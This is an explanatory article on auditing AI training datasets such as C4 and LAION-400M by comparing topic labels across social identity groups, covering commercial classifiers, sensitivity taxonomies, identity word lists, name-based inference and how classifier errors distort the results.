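# Topic classification of text by social identity: methods, classifier error and what the results show

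## What is measured when topics are compared across identity groups?

Topic classification by social identity is a way to audit large text collections, chiefly those developers use to train AI models. An auditor uses software to label each document by subject, sorts the documents by the social groups they mention, and checks whether subjects such as illness, crime or sex appear more often with some groups than with others. The collections run to hundreds of millions of documents, too many for anyone to read, so a table of topics by group serves as a rough picture of how a collection depicts people.

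*SoUnD Framework*, a paper by Díaz, Dev and three other Google researchers from a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, gives a small example of the procedure. It examines how older people are represented in C4, a large collection of English web text. The top topics for the term "elderly" were medical literature, retirement, assisted living, geriatrics and health conditions. Terms for old age were also rare, occurring about 110,000 times in a collection with roughly 80 million male pronouns.

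Getting such a result takes four steps. The auditor first runs every document through a topic classifier, which returns labels such as "Assisted Living", and then searches the same documents for words that name each group. The auditor next tabulates how often each topic occurs among the documents that mention each group. Finally, a person reviews the table and flags pairings that seem out of proportion or that match a stereotype. None of these steps identifies the claims a document contains about the elderly. An advertisement for stairlifts, a report of a clinical trial and a complaint about neglect in care homes could all add to the counts in the same few cells of the table.

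### The terms

The first step uses a *content classifier*, software that assigns a text one or more topic labels from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. This list is called the *taxonomy*, and it often groups narrow subjects under broad headings. A subject with no label in the taxonomy cannot show up in the audit, however common it is in the text. A *sensitive topic* is a subject that a provider or auditor has marked for special care, such as sex, health, religion, crime or war. Providers differ in which topics they mark.

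An *identity term* is a word or phrase that names a social group, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "elderly". Much text discusses people without naming their group, so an auditor may instead use an *inferred identity signal*, a guess at group membership from indirect evidence such as a name, a dialect, a pronoun or a person's appearance in a photograph. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) made such guesses by running classifiers for perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity on nearly 200 million image regions that show people.

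How much of a collection an audit covers depends on whether it relies on identity terms in the text or on guesses about identity. In the documentation for one of its models, NVIDIA reported that over 85% of samples in training sources such as news and web crawls do not explicitly mention age, gender or ethnicity. An audit that relied only on terms for these traits would cover less than 15% of those samples.

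*Disaggregation* means computing a result separately for each group instead of once for the whole collection. The auditor also needs a *baseline*, a rate to compare each group's figure with, such as the topic's rate among all documents or among all documents about people. A list of top topics is easy to misread without one. In the C4 analysis, medical literature was the top topic for "elderly" but also for "male". The result for "male" presumably reflects how clinical studies describe their subjects more than any view of men.

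The SoUnD preprint (Díaz and colleagues, 2023) described the health topics as disproportionately associated with old age, but the corresponding passage of the 2024 version omits "disproportionately". Ranking topics by frequency is different from comparing them with a baseline, and readers cannot convert one measurement into the other because the 2024 lists give topic names without rates.

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of texts on a topic that it labels with that topic. Its *false positive rate* is the share of texts not on the topic that it labels with it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents concern illness, and a classifier labels 80 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 as being about illness. Its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is only 5%, but 45 of the 125 documents it labels, more than a third, are about something else.

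Auditors can also calculate these error rates separately for each group. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine-learning systems, recommends breaking down accuracy and other metrics by subpopulation, because a much higher false positive rate for one group might make it problematic to use the model for decisions about that group. In a topic audit, such an imbalance also appears in the results as a difference between the groups.

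### Two collections: C4 and LAION-400M

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered copy of the English pages in the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues counted 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) in C4.

LAION-400M is a set of about 400 million pairs, also from Common Crawl, each made up of a link to an image and the English text that accompanied the image on its web page. According to its announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), the makers dropped every pair that scored below 0.3 for similarity on CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares pictures with text, and otherwise left the set "non-curated".

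Both collections are training data. Developers used C4 to train the language models T5 and Switch Transformer, and the paper *LAION-400M* (2021) described its pairs as the first public dataset large enough to train a CLIP-like model from scratch.

The filters that produced C4 removed every page containing any word from a list of obscene terms, so an audit of sexual topics in C4 will miss many of the relevant pages. Sources also differ on the size of C4. Díaz and colleagues give 356 billion tokens, not 156 billion, and do not explain the difference. LAION-400M holds links rather than images, so it shrinks as pages vanish from the web. When Girrbach and colleagues collected their copy in September 2022, they could recover 90.7% of the pairs. In December 2023 LAION (2023), the non-profit behind the dataset, temporarily withdrew all its datasets for a safety review, following reports that a larger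 one, LAION-5B, contained suspected child sexual abuse material. Two audits of LAION-400M from different years may therefore use somewhat different data.

### The SoUnD framework

SoUnD stands for "social representation in unstructured data", where "unstructured" means unlabelled. Earlier fairness audits mostly examined labelled datasets, where an auditor can count how the labels fall across groups, but in a web crawl the auditor has to create the labels first. Díaz and colleagues organise existing measurements, rather than proposing better ones, so that a team can plan an audit, repeat it and report it in a standard form. They call their own runs on C4 and LAION-400M "toy demonstrations".

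The framework groups its analyses under three headings.

- *Who is in the data?* These analyses look for the presence of people (faces, names, addresses) and for social characteristics, through identity terms, pronouns, dialect or perceived features in images.
- *What is in the data?* Here belong topics, offensive speech, and sexual or violent imagery, along with provenance: which websites the material came from, which countries, which years.
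- *How are the two associated?* An analysis of this kind takes one item from each of the other headings and computes the second separately for each value of the first. Topics split by identity terms are one such pairing.

The preprint's overview lists eight analyses of people and ten of content, which allows eighty pairings before anyone chooses the groups, so Díaz and colleagues advise against running them all. They suggest starting with general questions, such as whether the collection depicts people at all, then narrowing, with priority for age, gender and race or ethnicity in combination with sensitive content. They deliberately provide no master list of identities because the relevant categories, and the words for them, change with time and place.

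Every analysis has an entry with the same fields. The one for "Social Identity Terms X Topic" comes to this:

| Field | What the field records | Content of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The calculation to run | Distribution of topics in text, split by identity terms or inferred identity signals |
| Analysis object | Whether the calculation uses the data directly or a classifier's output | Inferred text signals, plus a list of identity terms |
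| Effort | Estimated time and cost with current tools | Low |
| Dependencies | Resources the auditor needs beforehand | A topic classifier, for example Google Cloud's content categories |
| Output | The form of the result | Distribution of topics for each identity group |
| Action | What to do with the result | Flag disproportionate associations with stereotypical or sensitive topics |

Díaz and colleagues include the "analysis object" field to mark analyses that are open to the biases of other models. A count of pronouns uses the text itself, while a topic label is inferred by another model. A result such as "elderly: assisted living" therefore reflects both C4 and the classifier.

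The entry's "low" effort rating concerns time and cost, and it assumes English text and Western groups. Díaz and colleagues expect more work elsewhere, both in the technical set-up and in deciding which groups to examine. Sending documents to an existing classifier takes little effort, but checking by hand whether it works equally well on text about each group is a separate job, and the entry has no field for it. The demonstrations also omit this check. Díaz and colleagues used a classifier "similar to" Google's commercial one and chose not to describe it in detail, so the elderly result has no error rate.

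The wording of the action also changes between versions. Auditors are to flag "disproportionate" associations in the preprint's entry, but "problematic" ones in the worked examples of 2024. An auditor can calculate whether an association is disproportionate given a baseline, but calling it problematic requires a judgement about what the data ought to look like.

### Who runs such analyses

Díaz and colleagues have three kinds of user in mind: teams that compare candidate training data, teams that prepare compliance audits and documentation, and researchers who study how changing a model's data affects the model. A team building a dataset can still add, remove or tag documents, but someone auditing another organisation's dataset usually cannot, and instead publishes a warning or decides not to use the data.

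An early outside audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues made a similar comparison, but of sentiment instead of topic. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention particular ethnicities. Of the sentiment-bearing words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so a figure for the whole collection averages over very different sources.

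Legal documentation is the newest and least strictly defined use of such comparisons. Under the AI Act's *Annex XI*, providers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union must document their training data, including "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". The Act's provisions on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which providers may sign to help demonstrate compliance, includes a template called the *Model Documentation Form*. On this form, providers describe their methods for addressing biases in the training data, "if any", in a recommended 200 words. Regulators can request the answer, but companies that build products on the model do not receive it by default. A topic-by-identity table would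 be a reasonable answer, but neither the Act nor the form requires one. NVIDIA's figure on explicit mentions of age, gender and ethnicity is an example of what developers publish at present, and it covers who is in the data but not how they are depicted.

### Real, biased, harmful

Suppose an auditor's table shows that "elderly" stands out on health topics. Three separate questions remain, and people often confuse them.

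A difference in topics between groups is real if it would remain with correct labels, correct identification of the group and a sensible baseline. Even in the simple case, there are reasons for doubt. The word "elderly" may itself make a classifier more likely to assign "Assisted Living", whatever the rest of the page is about. "Geriatrics" means the medicine of old age, so some association with "elderly" follows from the taxonomy alone.

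Older people have more illness than younger people, and assisted living exists largely for them, so in a collection that reflected the world accurately, text about older people would cover these topics somewhat more often. To call this difference a bias, an auditor has to name a standard that the data fail to meet, such as the actual rate of illness among older people, or a fuller picture in which they also work, travel and vote. The same table can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

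The main harm at issue is *representational harm*, which comes from how a group is depicted rather than from being denied a resource or opportunity. Whether a skew in training data leads to this harm depends on what developers do with the data and what the resulting model learns. Díaz and colleagues do not assign a fixed risk to any particular distribution. They acknowledge that it is often unclear which distributions cause harm downstream, but they consider some skews egregious enough to act on anyway.

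The answer to one of these questions can be no while the answer to another is yes. For example, a classifier may wrongly label ordinary text about a group as sexual. The association in the table is then false, but a developer who uses that label to filter the collection will still delete the text.

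## How do commercial classifiers assign topics and decide what is sensitive?

An auditor who rents or downloads a topic classifier instead of building one also gets its list of topics. The SoUnD framework's example is Google Cloud's Natural Language service, whose classifyText function sorts text into topics. Google offers the service to businesses for organising documents, and some design choices that hardly matter for that purpose matter a good deal for comparing groups.

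### A call to classifyText

The auditor sends one document per request, so classifying all of C4 would take 365 million requests. Each request contains either the text or the address of a stored file. One optional setting selects the model and taxonomy. Another gives the language, which the service otherwise detects automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Classifying Content*.

The service returns a list of categories, each with a name and a confidence score. The sample output in Google Cloud's *Content Classification Tutorial* includes "/Internet & Telecom/Mobile & Wireless/Mobile Apps & Add-Ons", with a confidence of about 0.65. Each name is a path from a broad heading to a narrower subject, though some paths contain only the broad heading. A Google training exercise includes both "/Computers & Electronics" and "/Computers & Electronics/Programming/Java (Programming Language)". The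 auditor therefore has to decide which level to count at. Counting by full path splits a subject into many small groups, while counting by top-level heading would put a hospice and a dental practice together under Health.

In a comment in its sample code for stored files, Google asks for at least 20 words of text. Most web pages easily meet that minimum but many image captions don't, so the service suits C4 better than it does the captions in LAION-400M.

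Google launched the categories in 2017, when Google Cloud put their number at more than 700, and updated them in 2022. The 2017 list is still the default, so an auditor can end up using it in two ways. A request that doesn't specify a model goes to the V1 model, which Google calls "legacy" in Google Cloud's *ClassificationModelOptions* and intends to stop supporting. A request that selects the better-performing V2 model but doesn't specify a category version still gets the 2017 categories. Google Cloud's *Natural Language V1 API* reference page, last updated in March 2026, still lists that default.

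Google's Python sample for classifying a string of text specifies the 2022 categories, but its sample for a stored file has no model setting and so gets the 2017 ones. Two auditors who copied different samples would label the same pages from different lists. If an audit names its classifier only as Google Cloud's content categories, as the SoUnD entry does, readers cannot tell which list it used.

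Users have also had to guess whether the service withholds low-scoring labels. In *Do all the returned categories of content classification have a confidence higher*, a post on a Google discussion forum, Song (2021) reported never seeing a score below 0.5. Another user replied that they believed the service omits anything lower and that customers cannot change the cut-off. The reply is unofficial and predates the 2022 categories. However, customers do lack a cut-off setting, since Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for the call, lists only the document and the model options as inputs. An auditor can apply a stricter cut-off afterwards but cannot request any labels the service leaves out.

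A cut-off like this could create a difference between groups. Suppose pages about elderly people tend to discuss illness together with housing and money, and score 0.45 for health, while pages about men include many clinical abstracts that score 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, the pages about elderly people would not be counted under health.

### What the confidence score means

In its sample code, Google says the score represents "how certain the classifier is that this category represents the provided text". A score of 0.65 for mobile apps does not mean that 65% of the text is about mobile apps. It also does not mean that 65% of labels with that score are correct, unless someone has checked the scores against human judgements and found this to be true. Google's moderation service produces similar scores, and Google tells customers in Google Cloud's *Moderate text* that they "shouldn't depend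 on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

The score does not measure intensity either. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher for violence than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may well find the slashing worse.

Confidence scores from different providers may not be comparable. Babel Street, which sells text-analysis software, scales its scores so that they sum to 1 across 21 categories. The score for an article about a nurse's training abroad would be split among Health, Education and Travel, so a cut-off of 0.5 might leave the article with no label. Google evidently estimates each attribute separately, since the 16 scores in its sample moderation response sum to 0.39.

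### Google's moderation service

Google has a separate function, moderateText, for finding harmful or sensitive text. It became generally available in summer 2023, according to Picard's *Moderating text with the Natural Language API*. The sample response lists all 16 "safety attributes", even those that score 0.00, so the auditor has to choose the cut-off.

Six of the attributes describe harmful or offensive content: Toxic, Derogatory, Insult, Profanity, Violent and Sexual. The other ten are subjects that a polite text can be about.

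| Attribute | What Google's definition includes |
|---|---|
| Health | Diseases, medication, vaccination, support groups |
| Religion & Belief | Faith, churches and other places of worship, astrology |
| Politics | Political news, discussion of social and public policy |
| Legal | Law firms, legal information, expert witnesses |
| Finance | Banking, loans, investing, insurance |
| War & Conflict | Wars, and also military services with no link to a war |
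| Public Safety | Organisations that provide relief |
| Death, Harm & Tragedy | Deaths, accidents, disasters, self-harm |
| Firearms & Weapons | Knives, guns, ammunition, holsters |
| Illicit Drugs | Recreational drugs, and also medicinal marijuana |

An auditor who counted every flag as "sensitive" would give equal weight to a slur against Muslims and a mosque's prayer times. Documents that mention veterans would be flagged for War & Conflict unusually often in almost any collection, because Google's category includes the armed forces even in peacetime. Google reserves Derogatory, one of the attributes for harm, for negative comments "targeting identity and/or protected attributes", so it should appear more often in documents that mention a group than in those that mention none, whatever the writers' attitude to that group. An auditor can avoid some of these problems by reporting each attribute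 separately and comparing groups with one another, not with the whole collection.

Google lists full support for nine languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, but "limited" support for Dutch, Russian, Hindi, Indonesian and Arabic. In a multilingual collection, a measured difference between Muslims and Christians could partly reflect the classifier's weaker support for Arabic than for English.

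### Other definitions of "sensitive"

Hive, which sells moderation software to online platforms, grades text by severity from level 0 to level 3, with separate scales for sexual content, hate, violence and other concerns. Hive's *Text Moderation* gives "my friend Jason is Jewish" as an example of level 0 for hate, but places a casual mention of someone's sexual orientation at level 1 for sexual content, "Potentially Sexual", along with kissing and relationship status. Hive says most adults would probably consider level 1 content benign. But an auditor who counted everything from level 1 upwards would find gay people associated with sexual content even if all the text about them was innocuous.

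The first level of Hive's hate scale, "Controversial", is harder to use in an audit because it already combines a group with a topic, which is the pairing the audit should measure. It includes text that connects a group with crime, health, politics, educational achievement or imprisonment, "even in an informational manner". A classifier that applied this scale perfectly would flag a health warning about gay men but could leave the same warning unflagged if it named no group.

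Other lists name only some social groups. In *Adding "Marijuana" and "Sensitive Social Issues" as Possible Content Safety Labels* (2021), the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI defined its label for social issues as content that may be insensitive, irresponsible or harmful to groups. The definition names belief, political affiliation, sexual orientation and gender identity, but not race, age or disability.

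Search companies also worry about what their own systems will answer. *Taxonomy and Analysis of Sensitive User Queries in Generative AI Search System* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a list of 12 categories for the South Korean search engine NAVER. Its definition of sensitivity includes the social, economic and political effects of a possible response. Health is listed with law as a "high-stakes" domain because a wrong answer could hurt someone. Asking where to watch Netflix for free is sensitive, as is a question designed to trick the system into a false answer. The felony crimes category excludes factual questions about how drugs make people feel. Jo and colleagues chose the word "sensitiveness" over "safety" because ideas of safety vary between cultures and services.

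Llama Guard, a safety model for conversations with AI, has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. It has no category for health, religion or politics. A neutral page about a church would therefore count as sensitive under Google's list but not under Llama Guard's.

*DeTexD* (Yavnyi, Sliusarenko and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the writing-software company Grammarly, proposed a much broader category called "delicate text", meaning text that is "emotionally charged or potentially triggering", so that engaging with it could lead to harm. Its 16 topics include age, religion, gender and sexual identity, and "race, ethnicity and origin", so belonging to a group is itself a delicate subject. How much text counts as delicate depends heavily on the threshold. Expert linguists marked 520 of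 1,023 paragraphs as delicate and rated their risk from 1 to 5, but the paper's classifier treats ratings of 1 and 2 as not delicate, which removes 180 of the 520, more than a third. The annotators' agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had written guidelines and a pilot round of training, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the concept itself.

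Each of these lists reflects its maker's concerns about messages on a platform or answers from a search engine, so it doesn't quite cover what an auditor of training data wants to know.

### How the list shapes the result

Even without classifier errors, the taxonomy would produce some associations, such as the one between "elderly" and geriatrics. Similarly, "Muslim" will be associated with Religion & Belief in any collection, so the strength of that association is poor evidence of how the text portrays Muslims.

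Headings can also mislead by grouping a neutral subject with a sensitive one. *Mapping for Domain Categories*, from the network-security company Infoblox, assigns abortion to the "Adult" group even where a page treats the subject historically, medically or legally. Microsoft's web filter for its Edge browser lists "Cults" under adult content. An auditor who used such headings to compare social groups would count medical pages about women, or pages about unconventional religious movements, as adult material.

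Providers also change their category lists. In one revision, Infoblox removed categories including "Major Global Religions" and "Health > Sexuality". Pages with those labels then had a different category or none, so a group's topics could change between two audits even if nobody had edited a page.

If a classifier has no category for a subject, it has to assign texts about that subject to another category. The chip maker NVIDIA offers a free classifier that puts every text into one of 26 classes, none of which is politics. The model documentation, *NemoCurator Domain Classifier*, gives an example in which the sentence "Politics is a popular domain" is classified as News. If much of the text about immigrants concerned immigration policy, an audit with this classifier might show them as a group in the news without showing that the subject was political.

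### Classifiers trained on Google's labels

NVIDIA's classifier also spreads Google's categories. NVIDIA trained it on 500,000 Wikipedia articles and a million Common Crawl samples that Google's Natural Language service had labeled. Developers can run the classifier on their own machines instead of sending Google a request for every document, which makes it practical for collections of this size.

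The 26 class names include Adult, Health, People_and_Society and Sensitive_Subjects. NVIDIA's documentation does not define any of them or say which version of Google's categories it used. "Sensitive_Subjects" therefore means, roughly, whatever Google's classifier put in a category like that when NVIDIA collected the labels. If Google's service tended to mislabel pages about some group, NVIDIA's classifier could learn to do the same, because it was trained on Google's labels. For the same reason, agreement between the two classifiers is weak evidence that either is right. NVIDIA reports high scores on 105,000 test samples but does not say who labelled them. If Google's service did, the scores measure how well NVIDIA's classifier reproduces Google's labels, not how often it is right.

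The copy processes only the first 512 tokens of a page, which is a few hundred words of English. If a long biography opens with a childhood in Lagos and ends with a fraud trial, the copy would label it based on the childhood.

NVIDIA extended the same labels to 52 languages. According to NVIDIA's *Multilingual Domain Classifier*, the company translated the English training data into 51 other languages and trained the model on one randomly chosen version of each sample at a time. The model thus learned to recognize Hindi pages about health from translated English pages, which may differ from what people write about health in Hindi. The taxonomy has the same gap as before, and the model also labels the Spanish sentence "La política es un dominio popular" ("Politics is a popular domain") as News. NVIDIA's data-preparation toolkit includes this classifier, with a default maximum of 2,000 characters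 per text and a setting that uses the labels to filter which documents stay in a collection.

### Language models as labellers

A newer approach is to describe the topics in ordinary language and ask a large language model to choose. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Organize the Web* for WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages by topic and format. They looked through existing directories, including Wikipedia's categories and Google's advertising categories, and drafted a short list. They then had Llama-3.1-405B label sample pages, revised the list where the results were unclear, and settled on 24 topics.

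For each page, the model receives the web address, up to 50,000 characters of text, the 24 topics with notes on what each includes, and five worked examples of difficult cases. It must choose the most prominent topic, answer with a letter from A to X, and then explain the choice. The probabilities it assigns to the 24 letters serve as confidence scores. Like Babel Street's scores, they sum to 1, so the score for a page on two subjects is split between them.

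The prompt includes the instruction "Avoid shortcuts such as word overlap between the page and the topic descriptions". Such shortcuts are the most concerning error for an auditor of identity terms, since a page containing the word "elderly" might otherwise be assigned to a topic about old age because of that word alone. The model may not follow the instruction, so an auditor would still have to test it on pages that differ only in the group they mention.

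The main advantage is that anyone can read the notes that define the topics. Social issues, protests and activism belong to Politics, so a page about a campaign for wheelchair ramps is political rather than medical. Health insurance and financial crime belong to Finance & Business, while Crime & Law covers law enforcement. Text about a group that appears mostly in reports of embezzlement would therefore be labelled as crime less often than text about a group that appears mostly in reports of burglary. Anyone who disagrees with a note can rewrite it and run the labelling again, which customers of Google's service cannot do. Wettig and colleagues give a note for every topic except Adult, which is probably the one an auditor would most want defined.

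The labels also depend on the order in which the topics and worked examples are presented, so Wettig and colleagues shuffle both for every document. They checked the effect of a different shuffle only on the 86% of pages where the model had been at least 75% confident, and it repeated its topic label for 98% of those. Labels for the remaining 14%, which presumably include many pages on mixed subjects, are likely to be less stable. If pages about one group are more often ambiguous, the shuffling could therefore produce a gap of a percentage point or two between groups.

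Labelling the whole collection of 200 billion tokens with the large language model would have cost too much, so Wettig and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier to do it. They trained it first on a million labels from a cheaper Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. It matched the large model on 93.5% of the pages that the large model had labelled with high confidence. NVIDIA likewise trained its classifier on another system's labels, in its case from Google's service. Both classifiers add their own errors to those already in their training labels.

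Large language models learn mostly from web text, so a model that assigns topic labels may already have absorbed the associations that a bias auditor is looking for. If it has learned to connect a group with crime, it may be more likely to choose Crime & Law for a borderline page about that group. Wettig and colleagues warn that reducing the web to a few categories can introduce errors and biases, and that their taxonomy is one of many valid choices, not a "ground truth". They suggest allowing several labels per page in future work, which would improve audits by identity because a page about a Muslim doctor's election campaign could then count under religion, health and politics instead of only one of them.

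## How is a text linked to an identity group?

An auditor has to assign documents to groups as well as topics, and a document can be about women, by a woman or addressed to women. These three sets of text cover different topics. Text about women might include a lot of biography and celebrity news. Text by women covers any subject they write about, including tax law and motorcycle repair, and text addressed to women includes a good deal of advertising. An auditor needs the text about women to study how a collection depicts them, and the text by women to study whose knowledge and interests went into it.

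Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, trained separate classifiers to recognise the gender of the person a text discusses, of its author and of its addressee. The classifier trained on authors identified the author's gender correctly 78% of the time in a new test set. When they used it to identify the gender of the person discussed, it was right 47% of the time, which is about chance. They also criticise word lists for not distinguishing these three relations. A search for "women" will match a history of the suffragettes, a blog post that begins "As women in engineering, we", and a page of gifts for women over 50.

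### Word lists

The simplest method is to search a text for words on a list of identity terms. Early lists were short, such as the 50 terms developers used to test a toxicity classifier. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) introduced a much longer list, TIDAL, which has 15,123 English entries covering race, nationality, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and gender.

TIDAL's starting terms come from United Nations population tables, a coding scheme for political events, Wikipedia's list of names for nationalities, and the glossaries of two American LGBTQ organisations. Linguists and software added grammatical variants, common misspellings and combinations with nouns for people. Contributors then researched each term's "sense context": what it can mean, whether people use it as an insult, and whether it has a common meaning unrelated to identity. For example, the entry for "trans" includes a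 warning that the word has other meanings, but the entry for "trans folks" does not.

About two thirds of the entries are combinations like "trans folks", so the list is less varied than its size suggests. The paper's counts of basic terms range from 1,277 to 1,565. Only 355 entries concern religion, and none cover age or disability, so researchers could not use TIDAL to repeat the SoUnD analysis of "elderly".

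Klu and Sethi tested several ways of matching the list against online comments in which people had already marked the identities. These are the errors for race, nationality and ethnicity:

| Matching method | False matches | Missed mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Any matching string of letters | 24,665 | 10 |
| Whole words, including all variants | 4,523 | 27 |
| Basic terms, ignoring grammatical endings | 4,079 | 32 |
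| Basic terms, only where they seem to describe a person | 2,764 | 586 |
| Trained language-processing model | 3,421 | 38 |

Matching any string of letters does badly because it finds terms inside other words, such as "asian" in "Caucasian". The trained model had the best overall F1, a score that combines false matches and misses. It scored 91.9%, slightly above the 91.1% for plain whole-word matching.

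Requiring the term to describe a person removed about a third of the false matches but missed far more real mentions. This matters for a topic audit because the filter excludes terms that modify nouns for anything other than people. It would probably drop "Black churches" and "gay bars", and with them some of the text about religion and nightlife.

Klu and Sethi also ran the tool on C4. They had no human labels there and treated whole-word matching as the correct answer, so their results don't measure how often whole-word matching is wrong on web pages. Human labels are also unreliable. When annotators picked out the identity words in 337 comments without help, their agreement was 0.40, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.76 when they could see the tool's suggestions, though some annotators may simply have accepted them.

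### Words with more than one meaning

Some ambiguous words produce false matches on the topics an auditor cares about. Gupta (2025), in *AskDoc*, studied r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors and other users medical questions. Posts there mention white discharge and black toenails, which a search for "white" and "black" would count as health text about white and Black people. Gupta therefore accepted a race word only if it appeared within about ten words of a word for the writer's gender, as in "33/F black". This works in a forum where people introduce themselves in that format, but most web pages don't contain such introductions.

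"Gay" is also a surname, so software that ignores capital letters would link athletics to gay men because of race reports about the American sprinter Tyson Gay. Auditors often convert text to lower case before searching it, as Gupta did, and as Klu and Sethi did in some of their experiments.

A language model can choose a term's meaning from context. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), a system for detecting hate speech, the prompt lists a term's possible meanings and asks the model to pick one before judging the text. If the meaning is very unclear, the model must assume a harmless one. An auditor could adapt this procedure for "black", but would also have to choose a default meaning. Image captions often give little context.

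Other list entries name a topic rather than the group. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) uses word lists to study stereotypes on Reddit. Its list for Hispanic people has 15 ordinary identity terms, 24 coded phrases, such as "cartel" and "secure the border", and 175 slurs. The coded phrases suit a search for stereotypes, but an auditor who used the whole list would find Hispanic people associated with crime and immigration because the search terms had selected text on those subjects.

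### What false matches do to the numbers

In the simplest case, false matches make a group look more like everyone else. Say that 15% of the documents that really mention a group are about illness, against 5% of other documents. If 30% of the auditor's matches are spurious, and are otherwise ordinary documents, the observed rate is

0.70 × 15% + 0.30 × 5% = 12%.

The group's rate appears to be 2.4 times the rate elsewhere, but it is actually three times as high. An auditor who has checked a sample of matches by hand and found that 30% are false can calculate the group's true rate: (12% − 0.30 × 5%) ÷ 0.70 = 15%.

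This correction fails if the false matches have unusual topics. If 60% of those matches were about illness, as might happen with "black toenails", the observed rate would be 28.5%, almost twice the true rate.

Dilution can also create a difference between two groups that have the same true rate. If the true rate is 15% for both, but 10% of one group's matches and 50% of the other's are spurious, the auditor will see 14% and 10%. Unequal dilution is likely, since "white" and "black" have many more unrelated uses than "Latino".

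### Groups that writers seldom name

Writers tend not to mention an identity that they expect readers to assume. A profile of a politician might say that she is a lesbian, while a profile of her straight colleague would mention his wife without saying that he is straight. The word "heterosexual" therefore appears mostly where sexuality is already the subject. When Díaz and colleagues looked up the topics for "heterosexuality" in LAION-400M, the top ones were all pornography. This is poor evidence of how the captions depict straight people, since nearly all captions of straight people don't mention their sexuality.

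"White" has the same problem, and it also has other meanings. Writers mainly describe people as white when they are discussing race, so a comparison of "Black people" with "white people" compares a fairly broad body of text with one that contains a lot about racism and politics.

People also seem to have less to say about an identity that others take for granted. *In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026) asked 1,004 people in the United States to describe their race, gender and sexual orientation in a few sentences. Members of racial minorities wrote 15% more about race than other participants. Gender minorities wrote 72% more about gender, and sexual minorities wrote 66% more about sexual orientation.

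Some settings, however, prompt writers to state a majority identity. The r/AskDocs forum asks for the writer's race, and 81% of the posts that gave one were by white people. Where writers aren't asked, it is usually safer to compare documents about a minority with all documents about people than with only those that name the majority.

### Entity linking and pronouns

The SoUnD demonstrations relied on *entity linking*, which matches words to entries in a knowledge base (a structured catalogue of people, places and concepts). The software finds a possible mention, looks up candidate entries and chooses the one that best fits the surrounding words. When this works, "Gay" in a race report links to a sprinter with that surname, and "gay" in a report on a Pride march links to the sexual orientation. One entry also covers several wordings, so the auditor doesn't have to list them all.

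The drawback is that readers cannot see which wordings the software matched to each entry. Díaz and colleagues name the entries but do not list these wordings or report how often the links were correct. The choice of entry also matters because "heterosexuality", for example, is a concept, and text about a concept may differ from text about the people it applies to.

Searching for pronouns finds many documents that never use a word like "woman". C4 has just under 50 million female pronouns and 80 million male ones. Díaz and colleagues did not count non-binary pronouns because they had no reliable way to separate "they" for one person from "they" for several. Counting every "they" would have included a lot of text about groups in the non-binary count.

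A pronoun search also doesn't show whom a text is about. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) counts gendered words in chatbot answers and warns that its matches include clients, patients, relatives and people in quotations. A page about a male surgeon and his female patients would count for both genders, and the topic label "Health" would apply equally to the surgeon and the patients.

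### Names

Tools that guess gender or race from names start with records that list names alongside gender or race, such as American birth records. If 77% of the people named Leslie in those records are women, the tool gives a new Leslie a 77% chance of being a woman. Many users then label every Leslie a woman, which is wrong for the other 23%.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared such guesses with how 19,924 authors of social-science articles described themselves. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. The table gives its error rates and those of predictrace, the most accurate of the four race tools.

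| What the tool guessed | Authors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | All | 4.6% |
| Gender | Chinese men | 13% |
| Gender | Chinese women | 43% |
| Gender | Transgender people | 57% |
| Gender | Non-binary people | 100% |
| Race or ethnicity | All | 14% |
| Race or ethnicity | White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese people | Under 10% |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African people | 55% to 80% |

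The race figures reflect lenient scoring, because Lockhart and colleagues counted a partly correct guess as correct. They doubt that more data would help much, since names often don't indicate a person's gender or race. For example, a masculine and a feminine Chinese name are both written "Zhang, Wei" in Roman letters. Because of slavery, Black and white Americans share many names, and Hispanic surnames are common in the Philippines as well as in Latin America.

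These rates come from academics and would differ in a web crawl. But if a tool recognises only some Black people, the "Black" row in a topic audit still describes people with distinctive names, whose lives and topics may not be typical. Error rates can also vary within a group. Among the academics, they varied with parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian authors.

### Dialect

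Dialect is evidence of who wrote a text or whose speech it quotes, but not of whom it discusses. Most dialect-based work on English training data concerns African American Language, a variety that many but not all African Americans use, as do some other people.

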